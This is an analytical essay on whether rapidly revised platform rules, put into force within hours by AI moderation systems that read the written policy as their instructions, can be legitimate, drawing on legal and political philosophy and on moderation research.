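# The Legitimacy of Fast-Changing Rules Enforced by AI

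## What makes a rule legitimate

Social media companies and a growing number of other institutions use AI systems to apply written rules to very large numbers of people, so staff can rewrite a rule in the morning and have the new version applied to millions of cases by the afternoon. Suppose that at nine o'clock a user posts a joke containing a mocking nickname for a religious group, and the platform's rules allow it. At eleven the policy staff add the nickname to their list of forbidden slurs. At noon an AI system checks the post against the new list and removes it, although the user has done nothing since posting it.

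Whether the user will accept the removal and whether the user ought to are separate questions. The essay *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) asks more generally why people put up with the power of others, and whether they should. Social scientists have mostly studied the first question and philosophers the second, and both groups call their subject "legitimacy."

An authority has perceived legitimacy when the people subject to it believe it has the right to make and apply its rules. It has normative legitimacy when it actually has that right, whatever people believe. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) make the same distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, calling the perceived kind "sociological." They point out that people who argue over the World Trade Organization's legitimacy are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about public opinion.

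Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. Suppose a platform's rule against slurs officially applies to everyone, but its staff secretly exempt large advertisers. Users who don't know about the exemption may wrongly believe the rules are legitimate. Similarly, a user who never hears of the eleven o'clock edit may accept the noon removal only because they assume the nickname was always forbidden. Conversely, suppose a forum's volunteer moderators consult its members, ban the promotion of a fraudulent investment scheme, and hear appeals from anyone they penalise. If most members stop believing that the moderators have any right to rule because of a false rumour that a rival scheme paid for the ban, the moderators lose perceived legitimacy, but their actual right to rule is unchanged.

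Most philosophical writing on normative legitimacy concerns states, which can imprison people, while a platform can take down a post or close an account. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that, like platforms, make rules and impose consequences for breaking them without being governments. They argue that the standard of legitimacy for such bodies should be lower than the one philosophers set for states, and lower than justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires for everyone to judge any institution just, and progress towards justice needs working institutions. So the user may think the nickname is harmless and the new rule is bad, and still accept that the platform was entitled to decide.

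Legitimacy does require, on their account, that people have "content-independent" reasons to comply, meaning reasons that do not rest on thinking the particular rule a good one. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. Someone who has read a rule and approved of it can rely on that judgement until the wording changes. But if the rules change every week, people have probably not read the current wording and can hardly be complying because of its merits. Their reason to comply has to come from the institution and how it works, so the faster the rules change, the more legitimacy depends on whether the institution deserves their trust.

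### Belief, justification and obligation

The descriptive tradition starts with the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people in it believe in its authority, and he found three sources for that belief: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the order. A rule that was just edited has no tradition behind it. Some users may have faith in a platform's founder, but most would have to rely on legality, that is, on confidence that the rule was made in a regular and rational way.

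In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is not the same as people believing it legitimate. Beetham thought Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, anyone who could manufacture the belief could manufacture legitimacy, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, whose results were drifting further from the shares of votes cast while the public believed in fair representation as much as before. Beetham argued that the system was therefore losing legitimacy before people publicly acknowledged it.

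Beetham's full test has three parts. Those in power must have acquired it and must use it according to established rules; beliefs they share with their subordinates must be able to justify those rules; and the subordinates must have done something that counts as consent in their society. An investigator applying the test to the noon removal would look beyond a survey of users and ask whether the staff followed the company's own procedure for changing the list, whether users and managers share any belief that would justify removing a post under wording that did not exist when the user wrote it, and whether clicking "I agree" on the terms of service amounts to consent. Beetham allows that people can give binding consent from pure self-interest, so a self-interested motive would not disqualify even a careless click. It is much less clear whether the convention of clicking to agree covers rules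 that the company has not yet written.

Beetham measures power against the beliefs of the society in question, not a universal standard, so this is not quite normative legitimacy either. An arrangement could pass because the shared beliefs are themselves bad. Beetham also has some sympathy for the reply that Weber never meant to separate belief from its grounds, and that people usually believe a regime is rightful because of something it does. For fast-changing rules, the objection remains useful as a warning about evidence. A survey taken the week after a change may show contented users even though the change already conflicts with what they think is fair.

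The psychologist Tom Tyler stays closer to Weber. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) treats legitimacy as a psychological property of an authority that leads people to think it appropriate and just, and so to feel that they ought to defer to its decisions. In a later account for public health lawyers, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) add trust and confidence in the authority as a further component. Researchers can measure these attitudes by asking people, which is why most of the experimental evidence on legitimacy, including Tyler's own long research programme on fair treatment, concerns perceived legitimacy in roughly this sense. Such evidence can show what makes people feel bound by a rule, but it cannot by itself show that they are right to feel bound.

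### Why acceptance matters to the people who make rules

The practical argument for legitimacy is that people follow rules they consider legitimate even when nobody is watching. Tyler and Mentovich contrast this with deterrence, which works by making rule-breakers expect to be caught. In their example, a driver stops talking on the phone when a patrol car comes into view, but the effect lasts only while the car is there. Smoke detectors and flight attendants can enforce a smoking ban on an aircraft, but nothing similar monitors people who eat and drink too much at home. This problem became severe during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments issued rules on masks and distancing that they could not enforce in every shop and kitchen. Tyler and Mentovich cite research from the United States and Europe in which a sense of obligation to obey the law helped to explain who complied. They also cite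 studies suggesting that threats can weaken people's existing motives to comply, so that surveillance creates a need for more surveillance.

Some rules do not depend on legitimacy. Few people care which side of the road their country drives on, and once the choice is made nearly everyone has reason to keep to it. Legitimacy becomes contested when a rule forbids something that people enjoy or do not think wrong, as many platform rules do.

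A platform whose AI system can inspect every post depends somewhat less on users' sense of obligation, but it still benefits from it. Users misspell slurs and invent coded terms to slip past filters, and although newer systems catch more of these tricks, detecting each attempt still takes effort. People who feel cheated can also leave or appeal every decision. Institutions other than platforms mostly govern conduct that takes place away from screens, where the old limits on watching people still hold. Even if perfect enforcement made perceived legitimacy useless to the enforcer, it would not show that the enforcer had the right to make the rule.

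### Rules, standards and two kinds of consistency

So far "rule" has meant any written requirement, but lawyers use the word more narrowly. To them, a rule fixes in advance which facts trigger which consequence, while a standard names the relevant consideration and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual example of a 50 mile per hour speed limit as a rule and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed as a standard. Most provisions fall somewhere between the two. Rules make it easier for people to know the consequences of their actions beforehand, and they leave officials less room for favouritism. Standards work better in cases that nobody foresaw.

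Platforms have moved a long way towards rules. By Keydar and colleagues' count, Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024. Facebook's parent company, Meta, cut it to roughly 1,300 in January 2025. The policy now spells out definitions, exceptions and particular forbidden comparisons. Such detail goes out of date, which is part of why edits are frequent. If the platform in the opening example had simply forbidden users to demean people for their religion, no one would have needed to edit the text at eleven o'clock. But a standard can be applied differently without any change to its wording. The nickname might still have been allowed at nine and removed at noon because a reviewer or a model had started to classify it differently, and the user would have had no edit to find.

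Both devices are supposed to deliver consistency, which can be of two kinds. Consistency across persons means that like cases are decided alike at a given time, and consistency over time means that the same rule or procedure applies tomorrow as today. Fast enforcement can provide the first without the second. Psychologists who study fairness have long distinguished the two. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) reviewed four earlier studies that found consistency to be the main test people apply to a procedure. The one study that separated the two kinds found that people gave more weight to consistency across persons. That finding would support revising rules quickly, but a single study is thin evidence, and Tyler's own interviews complicate it. Among 652 Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts, consistency was not one of the seven things that independently shaped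 judgements of fairness. That may be because someone stopped once by the police often doesn't know how officers treated anybody else, whereas a user whose joke was removed can often find it still posted on another account.

AI enforcement may well treat people more consistently, because a single model applies one set of instructions to every case, whereas thousands of human reviewers read a policy in slightly different ways and get tired. Keydar and colleagues doubt that this gain is assured. Language models, which are trained on large bodies of text and which platforms have begun to use for enforcement, weigh context much as a judge applying a standard would, so a detailed rule can turn back into something like a standard when it is enforced. The models may also flag posts by minority groups more often. Keydar and colleagues argue mainly from how such models work, and they illustrate the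 argument with a simplified tutorial prompt that leaves hate speech undefined, not with measurements of uneven treatment on Facebook. A model that receives the whole policy as its instructions, a method known as policy-as-prompt, has less to fill in for itself. But the doubt is reasonable, so equal treatment has to be checked by comparing cases, not assumed because one model made all the decisions.

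Fast revision weakens consistency over time almost by definition. It can also weaken consistency between like cases, depending on what the platform does with older posts. No software setting can both protect posts that were allowed when written and treat identical posts alike. If the system applies the eleven o'clock wording to everything, then by noon all the jokes with the nickname are gone, including those that were allowed when people wrote them. If it applies the wording only to new posts, the older jokes stay up while identical new ones are removed.

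Consistency over time is not always worth keeping. *Pitfalls of administering justice in an inconsistent world* (2011), an article about judges and sentencing, lists reasons a decision-maker may depart from earlier practice: new information or changed circumstances, a conflicting moral conviction or other principle, and demands from several audiences for harsher or more lenient readings of a rule. Such demands are more a pressure than a justification. Because the public sees only that a rule's wording has changed, it may not be able to tell whether a platform learned something new about a slur or gave in to a lobby.

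### Pace, enforcer and procedure

The user who lost a post at noon has several complaints that are better considered separately. One is about pace, because the rule changed within a morning. Another is that an AI system enforced the rule instead of a person. The user also objects to the procedure, because no one gave notice (told users the new wording before applying it to them) or asked what they thought.

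The speed of a rule change, the lack of notice and enforcement by AI can vary independently. If a platform changes a rule within hours and says nothing, users have just as much reason to object to the speed and the silence when a human moderator enforces it. If an AI system enforces a rule that has stood unchanged for five years, they can object only to the use of AI. A platform can also change a rule within hours and still announce the change, explain it, exempt existing posts and offer an appeal to a person. Governments have made rules quickly without AI, and automated systems have enforced rules that were decades old. On platforms, however, the three tend to occur together, because cheap automated enforcement makes frequent edits practical and frequent edits leave little time for consultation. So when users say they distrust "AI moderation", it is hard to know which part they distrust,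 and a remedy for one part may do nothing for the others. For example, slowing down the edits will not satisfy a user who wanted a human to read their post.

The main views differ over which of these matters most. On one view, rules must be stable, because people can plan around requirements, and fairly be held to them, only if the requirements last long enough to be known. On another, rules should change as fast as the conduct they govern, since a rule that lags behind new forms of abuse fails to protect the people it was meant for. On a third, fair procedure matters more than pace, so people will accept, and should accept, even rapid change if those in charge make it openly, listen to those affected and correct their mistakes. A fourth, more deflating view challenges the other three but concerns only perceived legitimacy. On this view, acceptance depends on outcome favourability, or how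 far a decision gives people what they want or agree with, and the user who lost the joke would have objected little to the same edit, made at the same speed, if it had removed a joke at their expense.

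## How AI puts a revised rule into force within hours

In the opening example, staff edited a rule at eleven o'clock, and an AI system removed a joke under it by noon. This is possible when the system uses the written rule as its instructions, so an edit affects its next decision. With most earlier automated systems, the same edit might have taken months to change what they removed.

### Why a rule change used to take months

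*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the older pipeline. Policy staff write guidelines, and annotators label large numbers of posts as allowed or forbidden. Engineers then train a classifier on the labelled posts, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the annotators', and use it on new posts.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this kind of classifier infers the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common. It never receives the policy itself, so when staff forbid a nickname that used to be allowed, they can't update the classifier by editing a sentence. They need to add new examples and correct the old ones, because every stored post with the nickname is still labeled "allowed" and would teach the classifier the old rule again.

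Relabelling can be a large job. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and a single policy change changed the labels of 10,000 of them. Adding one slur to a list would change far fewer. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical, but a platform that keeps the old labels trains its classifier on a mixture of two rule versions.

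Human reviewers have to learn the new wording too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) points out that some take longer than others, so for a while two reviewers may apply different versions of the same rule.

### The loop that OpenAI described

In that 2023 announcement, OpenAI described a shorter process that used GPT-4, its leading language model at the time. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small number of example posts. GPT-4 then labels the same posts using the guideline, without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its label, look for ambiguous terms in the guideline, and edit the wording. They repeat the cycle with the new text until they are satisfied, and the finished policy goes into use. If there are too many posts for GPT-4 to handle, engineers can use its labels to train a much smaller model.

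OpenAI said this method cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours". It published no timings for any actual policy, and it sells access to the model, so the phrase is best read as describing what the method makes possible. The method does remove the two slowest steps, mass labelling and retraining. People still have to write and check the new text, and Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) observe in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this work now determines how quickly a policy can change. Using the optional smaller model brings retraining back, although a machine now supplies the labels.

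As a hypothetical example of the loop, suppose the staff who banned the nickname collect 200 test posts and the experts label them. On the first run the model agrees with the experts on 164 posts, or 82%. The staff find that in 22 of the 36 disagreements the model removed posts by people who quoted the nickname to condemn it. The rule didn't mention quotation, so they add a sentence that allows it. On the second run the model gets 20 of those 22 posts right, but it now also allows four abusive posts that put the nickname in quotation marks to get around the rule. Agreement rises to 90%, with 20 disagreements left. The work might take an afternoon.

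A test of that size can miss many changed verdicts. Suppose the platform receives a million posts a day and the added sentence changes the verdict on 0.5% of them. Then 5,000 posts a day undergo a verdict flip, meaning they get a different verdict from the one they would have received under the old wording. A random sample of 200 posts would contain one flipped post on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). Experts usually pick difficult posts for their test set, which helps them find the ambiguities they already suspect.

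Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky and judged that 2.7% broke its rules. At that rate, a million posts would contain about 27,000 violations. Changed decisions on 5,000 posts would equal nearly a fifth of that number.

### What platforms have adopted

OpenAI turned the approach into a product in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Each model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. Because the policy arrives with each request, a developer can change it between one post and the next. OpenAI said that its internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It also said that it often launches a new model under strict policies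 and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In March 2026 the company published ready-made teen safety policies, which OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes as "formatted as prompts", so even a small forum can adopt them by copying the text.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, and that reasoning through a policy takes too much time and computing power to do for every post. In some of its own launches, it spent as much as 16% of all computing on such reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. This can slow a rule change, because if staff forbid something the small classifier does not recognise as relevant, the new wording will have little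 effect until engineers retrain the classifier.

Written instructions seem to work well enough for platforms to rely on them. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's label definitions, the principles behind them and detailed rules, then compared the results with their own labels. On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are real violations with the share of real violations found; 1 is perfect.) Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. Giving the models past decisions instead of rules worked about as well, but took far longer and, on commercial models, cost about three times as much.

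Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 volunteer-moderated communities, has begun to offer the method to its moderators. Its older tool, Automod, matches words and patterns from lists that moderators have to maintain. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), the new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post falls within the intent of a rule that moderators have written in plain language. Moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether a matching post goes to their queue, is filtered or is removed. They can preview a rule's effect before switching it on (Hutchinson, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, 2026) and look through logs afterwards. Reddit had tested the tool in about 700 communities by August 2026 and then opened it to all new ones. It has promised not to change existing enforcement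 until moderators and the company have tested the replacements.

Meta is moving faster but disclosing less. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it promises a phased introduction, in which a new system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing one in every test. The Financial Times has since reported that language models have replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises that reporting, Meta expects AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. AI reportedly made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers in internal tests, but some employees complained that the company was going too fast and measuring too little. Meta rejects the criticism. It has not published how long a rule change takes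 to reach the models.

Other platforms still use older methods. On Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues report, an outside company's automated system labels nudity, gore and similar content, while human moderators label rudeness, intolerance and threats. Neumann and colleagues say that cost, bias and weaker performance in languages other than English have kept language models from being widely used without other systems or people. Judging by Meta's figures, cost already seems to be a smaller obstacle for the biggest companies. Still, only a minority of platforms can put new wording into force the same day, and those that can don't necessarily do so every day.

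### Posts written under the old wording

A model judging a post doesn't consider when it was written unless engineers supply the date. A platform therefore has to decide how a revised rule applies to older posts. If it doesn't, the outcome will depend on how its system is designed. The platform can exempt all older posts, apply the new version to all of them, or recheck a post only when something sends it back through the system, such as a complaint from another user. Under the third option, one of two identical jokes posted the same morning could be removed because someone reported it, while the other stays up.

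Testing rules on old posts is already routine. Reddit's moderators can try a Rules Hub rule on earlier posts before switching it on, according to Android Authority. Enforcing a rule retroactively takes little more than a decision to act on the test results.

Cost puts some limit on rechecking old posts. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini over their 4,000 posts with the fullest instructions, or a little over one cent a post. At that price, checking a million old posts would cost about $12,000, and checking a billion about $12 million. A large platform is unlikely to spend millions after every rule change, though it could search for the nickname first and check only the matches. A small community could afford to recheck everything it has ever published.

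Sparing the older posts takes more record-keeping, because the platform has to store every version of the rule and know which one was in force when each post went up. Palla and colleagues propose something similar for auditing, a "prompt genealogy" that would log each change to a prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers keep a history of their code. The same log would let the system look up the wording that applied at nine o'clock. Without it, a person who hears the user's appeal may be unable to find out what the rule was when the user posted.

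### Why the same rule can produce different verdicts

Under policy-as-prompt, the written rule is one of several things that decide each case, and the others can change without any public edit.

The phrasing of a policy can change the verdicts a model gives. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists on a music service, which moderators had sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. They gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, the same policy in several forms, including one with bullet points, one with altered punctuation, a shortened one and a padded one. The bulleted form gave the best accuracy and the padded form the worst. The shortened and repunctuated forms had almost the same accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%, but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that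 the choice between these two forms changed the outcome for some users.

Later models seem steadier. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy a model received, 95% to 96% of its verdicts stayed the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a stricter test on models that judge whether other AI systems have behaved safely, a task similar to moderation. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, had three people certify each kind of rewrite as equivalent, and subtracted the share of verdicts that flipped when they reran the same prompt. The rewrites still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts. In three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite was moving the exceptions to the front. Real changes from a strict to a lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the lenient direction, so the models do respond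 to what an edit means. In a larger model they added, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording caused no flips beyond those from rerunning the prompt.

Sensitivity to phrasing may therefore be a temporary fault, at least for platforms that can afford the strongest models. Platforms that have to judge millions of posts cheaply have a reason to use small models, which can be very unstable. In one test, *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the two letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions to Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The swap reduced the share of acceptable items the model wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%.

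The company that makes the model can also affect how a platform's rule is enforced. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which a model ranks its maker's instructions above those of the business that uses it, and the business's above those of the end user. A rule that a platform writes into its prompt therefore ranks below the maker's instructions. Suppose a support forum for abuse survivors allows graphic accounts of violence, but the model's maker has told the model to treat such accounts as harmful. The model may follow its maker's instruction over the forum's rule, and the forum's moderators may never see that instruction.

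A platform can avoid this problem by running a model itself, but it cannot as easily avoid the effects of the model's training. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta had trained specifically to detect unsafe content using a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, it scored 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap, and it kept enforcing something closer to the list it had learned.

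Users see only the published rule. Palla and colleagues point out that the prompt becomes a separate document, because the text that people find clear may not be the one that a model applies best. The two can come to differ, and companies have reasons to keep the prompt private. Neumann and colleagues mention volunteer moderators who fear that publishing it would make evasion easier. They also expect communities to rewrite their own guidelines into whatever form the AI handles well. Long policies make it harder to know which rules a model applies. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy and 3,014 in Bluesky's. They asked two models to judge posts that Bluesky had already moderated and to cite the parts of its 177 rules that supported each verdict, and 40% of the rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have fitted any post in the sample, but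 editing a rule that the model does not use would change only the public text.

A platform can also change what it enforces for everyone without changing its published rules. Lu and colleagues built a system that would allow this, because it contains no written policy. It compares each new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and retrieves the 16 most similar. Each retrieved case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and if none is, a person decides. Staff change the policy by relabeling cases in the library. This avoids the trouble with phrasing and gives auditors definite cases to inspect. Keydar and colleagues call the general problem "rules by the millions", meaning the vast number of tiny, unwritten rules that an AI system in effect applies to particular contexts.

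Replacing the model can have the same effect. Meta had reportedly been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta says that its Community Standards are not changing and that the "only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies." But a different model can reach different decisions on many posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the same instructions and tested them on a random sample of posts. Of the posts Gemini flagged, 55% were real violations, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6. Gemini found 67% of the violations and GPT-5.6 found 58%. At those rates, for every 100 real violations, Gemini would wrongly flag about 55 posts and GPT-5.6 about 129. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so these figures are imprecise. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were real violations,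 both models reached an F1 score of 0.92.

An outside supplier can also change a model without telling its customers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how language models and a moderation service treated sensitive topics and found undocumented changes. The researchers could not tell whether these came from a new company policy, an update made for other reasons, or the models' ordinary randomness.

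Neumann and colleagues conclude from such problems that a prompt alone cannot guarantee that a model follows the rules. They want platforms to test how prompts behave across the whole stack and to give the people affected disclosure and a way to contest decisions. They also argue that because AI cannot take responsibility for what it does, it should only assist human decisions. Greater accuracy would not answer this last argument, but the argument may not rule out automated enforcement, since a company can take responsibility for its machines' verdicts as it does for its employees'. To do so, the company must be able to find out why a verdict went wrong, which Palla and colleagues see as the main difficulty. The fault may lie in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both, and the policy writers, the engineers and the model's supplier may each be able to blame the others.

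### How often written rules change

Researchers in Bremen and Berlin keep the Platform Governance Archive, a collection of the rules that platforms have published. *The Platform Governance Archive v1* (2023) documents the first edition, which covers the terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram up to the end of 2021. It contains 354 versions of those twelve documents, or about 30 each over lives of up to almost two decades, which is roughly two or three a year. According to HIIG's *From disinformation to hate speech*, the archive has since grown to 79 policies on 18 platforms and now checks them every day. A daily check could still miss a rule that staff changed and then reversed within a few hours.

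Another way of counting gives a much faster pace. *All Change No Fix*, a report by the advocacy group Decode Democracy, counts 321 policy changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021. Facebook made 110 of them, about six a month. Those months included the start of the pandemic and a US presidential election, and the count also includes changes to data policies and product features. Neither count comes near one change a day.

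Reddit's communities write their own rules, which makes it possible to compare different kinds of rule. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, collected 10,183 archived rule pages from 2,281 communities between 2011 and July 2023 and sorted the rules into twelve categories. They defined the volatility of a category k as

V(k) = Σ |c(s, t, k) − c(s, t−1, k)| ÷ Σ c(s, t, k)

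where c(s, t, k) is the number of rules in category k that community s had in month t, and both sums run over all communities and months. The top of the fraction adds up every change in the number of rules from one month to the next. The bottom adds up all the rules observed in all the months. A community with three off-topic rules in ten monthly snapshots adds 30 to the bottom and, if the number never changes, nothing to the top.

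Rules about enforcement, which tell users how moderators will treat them, had the highest volatility, at 1.08 (2,710 changes for 2,499 rules observed). Rules on hate speech had a volatility of 0.82, and rules against off-topic and low-effort posts had the lowest, at 0.70. Van Koevering and colleagues infer that communities agree more easily on what to forbid than on how to enforce it.

The volatility formula registers a change only when the number of rules in a category changes, so a complete rewrite of a rule may not count. The archive holds only four or five snapshots per community on average, so a volatility of 1.08 does not show that the typical enforcement rule changes every month. An AI model sorted the rules into categories, and it matched the majority of human coders on 67% of a test sample. When it mistakenly puts a reworded off-topic rule under enforcement, the error counts as a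 change in both categories and has a larger effect on the smaller one. Such errors could explain part of the gap between 1.08 and 0.70.

Communities also often rewrite their rules wholesale. Van Koevering and colleagues found 2,691 cases in which at least half of a community's mix of rules changed between one snapshot and the next. Their data end a month before OpenAI described its loop, so moderators made these changes by hand, without models that could apply a new rule as soon as it was written.

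All of these counts rely on text that platforms and communities have published. Palla and colleagues point out that even the people who run such systems have trouble deciding which prompt changes to record, because logging every altered comma is a burden and leaving one out may hide a real shift in enforcement. A platform could edit its prompt every day without changing its published rules, and no archive would show the edits.

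## The case for stable rules

The best-known argument for stable rules comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised in 1969), in which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding every dispute separately, without any rules. Later he keeps his rules secret, punishes people for acts that were legal when they committed them, and issues rules that nobody can understand, that contradict each other or that demand the impossible. He also enforces something different from what he announced. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the seventh failure as changing the rules so often that "the subject cannot orient his action by them". Legal scholars often use the term "constancy" for the requirement that rules not change too often.

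The noon removal in the opening example was retroactive, because the platform applied the eleven o'clock wording to a nine o'clock post. That would be just as objectionable if the platform had not changed its rules for ten years. Stable rules matter more to a user who read the rules carefully last week and posts the nickname at half past eleven. The new wording is not retroactive for this user, who could have found it by rereading the list that morning. But nobody can reread the rules before every post, and a platform that edits them often enough in effect requires people to do so.

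### From knowing a rule to owing it obedience

Fuller's complaint about frequent change can be set out as an argument about legitimacy:

1. People can follow a rule only if they can know what it requires.
2. If an authority changes its rules often enough, people cannot keep up with them.
3. People owe an authority obedience only while it does its own part, and an authority that punishes them for breaking rules they could not have known is not doing its part.
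4. So an authority that changes its rules often enough, and punishes people for breaking them, loses its claim to their obedience.

The conclusion concerns normative legitimacy, so a survey that found users content would not refute it.

In 1977, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz built an account of the rule of law on the point that people have to know a rule to follow it. According to *Two Types of Formalism of the Rule of Law*, Raz thought the basic idea behind requirements like Fuller's was that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. He called this a formal idea because it leaves open whether a tyrant or a democratic majority makes the law, and whether the law is just. That makes it useful for judging platforms, because a company can meet the requirement even though its users never elected anyone.

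The claim that obedience depends on the authority doing its part comes from Fuller's account of duty. Fuller thought that some reciprocity lies behind all the duties people owe each other, though not every duty arises from a bargain. For example, a citizen's duty to vote lapses if the citizen knows that officials will not count the ballot. Fuller saw law in the same way, as a joint undertaking in which rulers make rules that people can learn and follow, and people follow them. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), he concluded that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that is "changed every minute".

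Fuller made the stronger claim that Rex had failed to make law at all. Pomona College's notes reject this, because a state can have immoral laws that nobody has a duty to obey. They add that someone directing henchmen to do great evil would also need to give clear and steady orders, so it is odd to call these requirements a morality. The first objection does not affect the argument about legitimacy, because a user whose post has disappeared does not care whether the platform's rules count as law. The objection is only that commands can be law even when nobody has a duty to obey them.

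The second objection is more troublesome and goes back to the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's main opponent. Harmon (2025), in *Declaring Law*, recounts that Hart thought Fuller's principles were only rules of efficiency, and that instructions for poisoning someone could satisfy them just as well. If Hart was right, constancy is a technique for getting people to comply, and an authority that can enforce its rules without it has no reason to keep them stable. Rex needed his subjects to know the rules because otherwise they would not obey, but a platform that can check every post can keep the nickname off its pages even if no user has heard of the ban.

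Fuller answered that departing from these principles is an "affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Judging people by rules they had no chance to follow shows indifference to their ability to govern themselves. If we stop regarding people as capable of following rules, Fuller added, then "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him". This describes a silent filter rather well. Harmon also reports Fuller's distinction between legislation, which gives citizens a framework for pursuing their own ends, and "managerial direction", which tells subordinates in detail how to achieve a superior's ends. A restaurant manager can change the cooks' instructions several times in an evening without wronging them. Most people who post on a platform are more like citizens than cooks, because they are pursuing their own ends.

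The appeal to dignity gives users a much stronger complaint against penalties under wording they could not have known than against the deletion of a post. A platform that suspends the half-past-eleven user, or takes away a month's advertising income, treats the user as someone who did wrong, while one that only deletes the post and explains that the rule is new makes no such accusation.

### How fast is too fast

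The remaining premise, that people cannot keep up, is a claim about speed, and a simple model shows how it depends on the pace of change. Suppose that a user looks at the rules at random moments, r times a day on average, and that the timing has nothing to do with when the rules change. The chance that the user has still not looked t days after a change is e^(−rt). If the rules change every T days, the average of that chance over the T days before the next change is

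(1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

which is the share of time that the user is out of date. The product rT is the average number of times that the user looks at the rules between one change and the next, and the result depends on nothing else. A platform could therefore make up for changing its rules twice as often by getting users to learn of changes twice as fast. The table gives the share for two users, one who looks every 30 days on average and one who looks every day.

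| Time between changes | Out of date, looking monthly | Out of date, looking daily |
|---|---|---|
| 378 days | 8% | under 1% |
| 146 days | 20% | under 1% |
| 48 days | 50% | 2% |
| 7 days | 89% | 14% |
| 5 days | 92% | 20% |
| 1 day | 98% | 63% |

A change every 146 days is two and a half a year, about the pace the Platform Governance Archive recorded for each document it tracked. Decode Democracy's much broader count for Facebook works out at one change every five days. The monthly user would be out of date a fifth of the time at the first pace and nearly always at the second.

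The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because most edits don't concern most people. If the rules change weekly but only one edit in twenty touches anything the monthly user would post, the relevant rules change every 140 days and the user is out of date about them 21% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that users learn of changes only by chance. Showing people the current rule when they are about to break it would make r very large, and defenders of fast revision rely on this reply.

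The table doesn't mark a point at which rules become too unstable to bind anyone. Fuller's rule that changes every minute is a total failure, but real cases fall short to varying degrees. *The Internal Morality of Criminal Law* suggests that, on Fuller's view, law that conforms poorly to the eight principles is in "legally poor shape". Raz likewise thought that stability, unlike retroactivity, is a matter of degree, and that a legal system might reasonably give up some stability for other goals.

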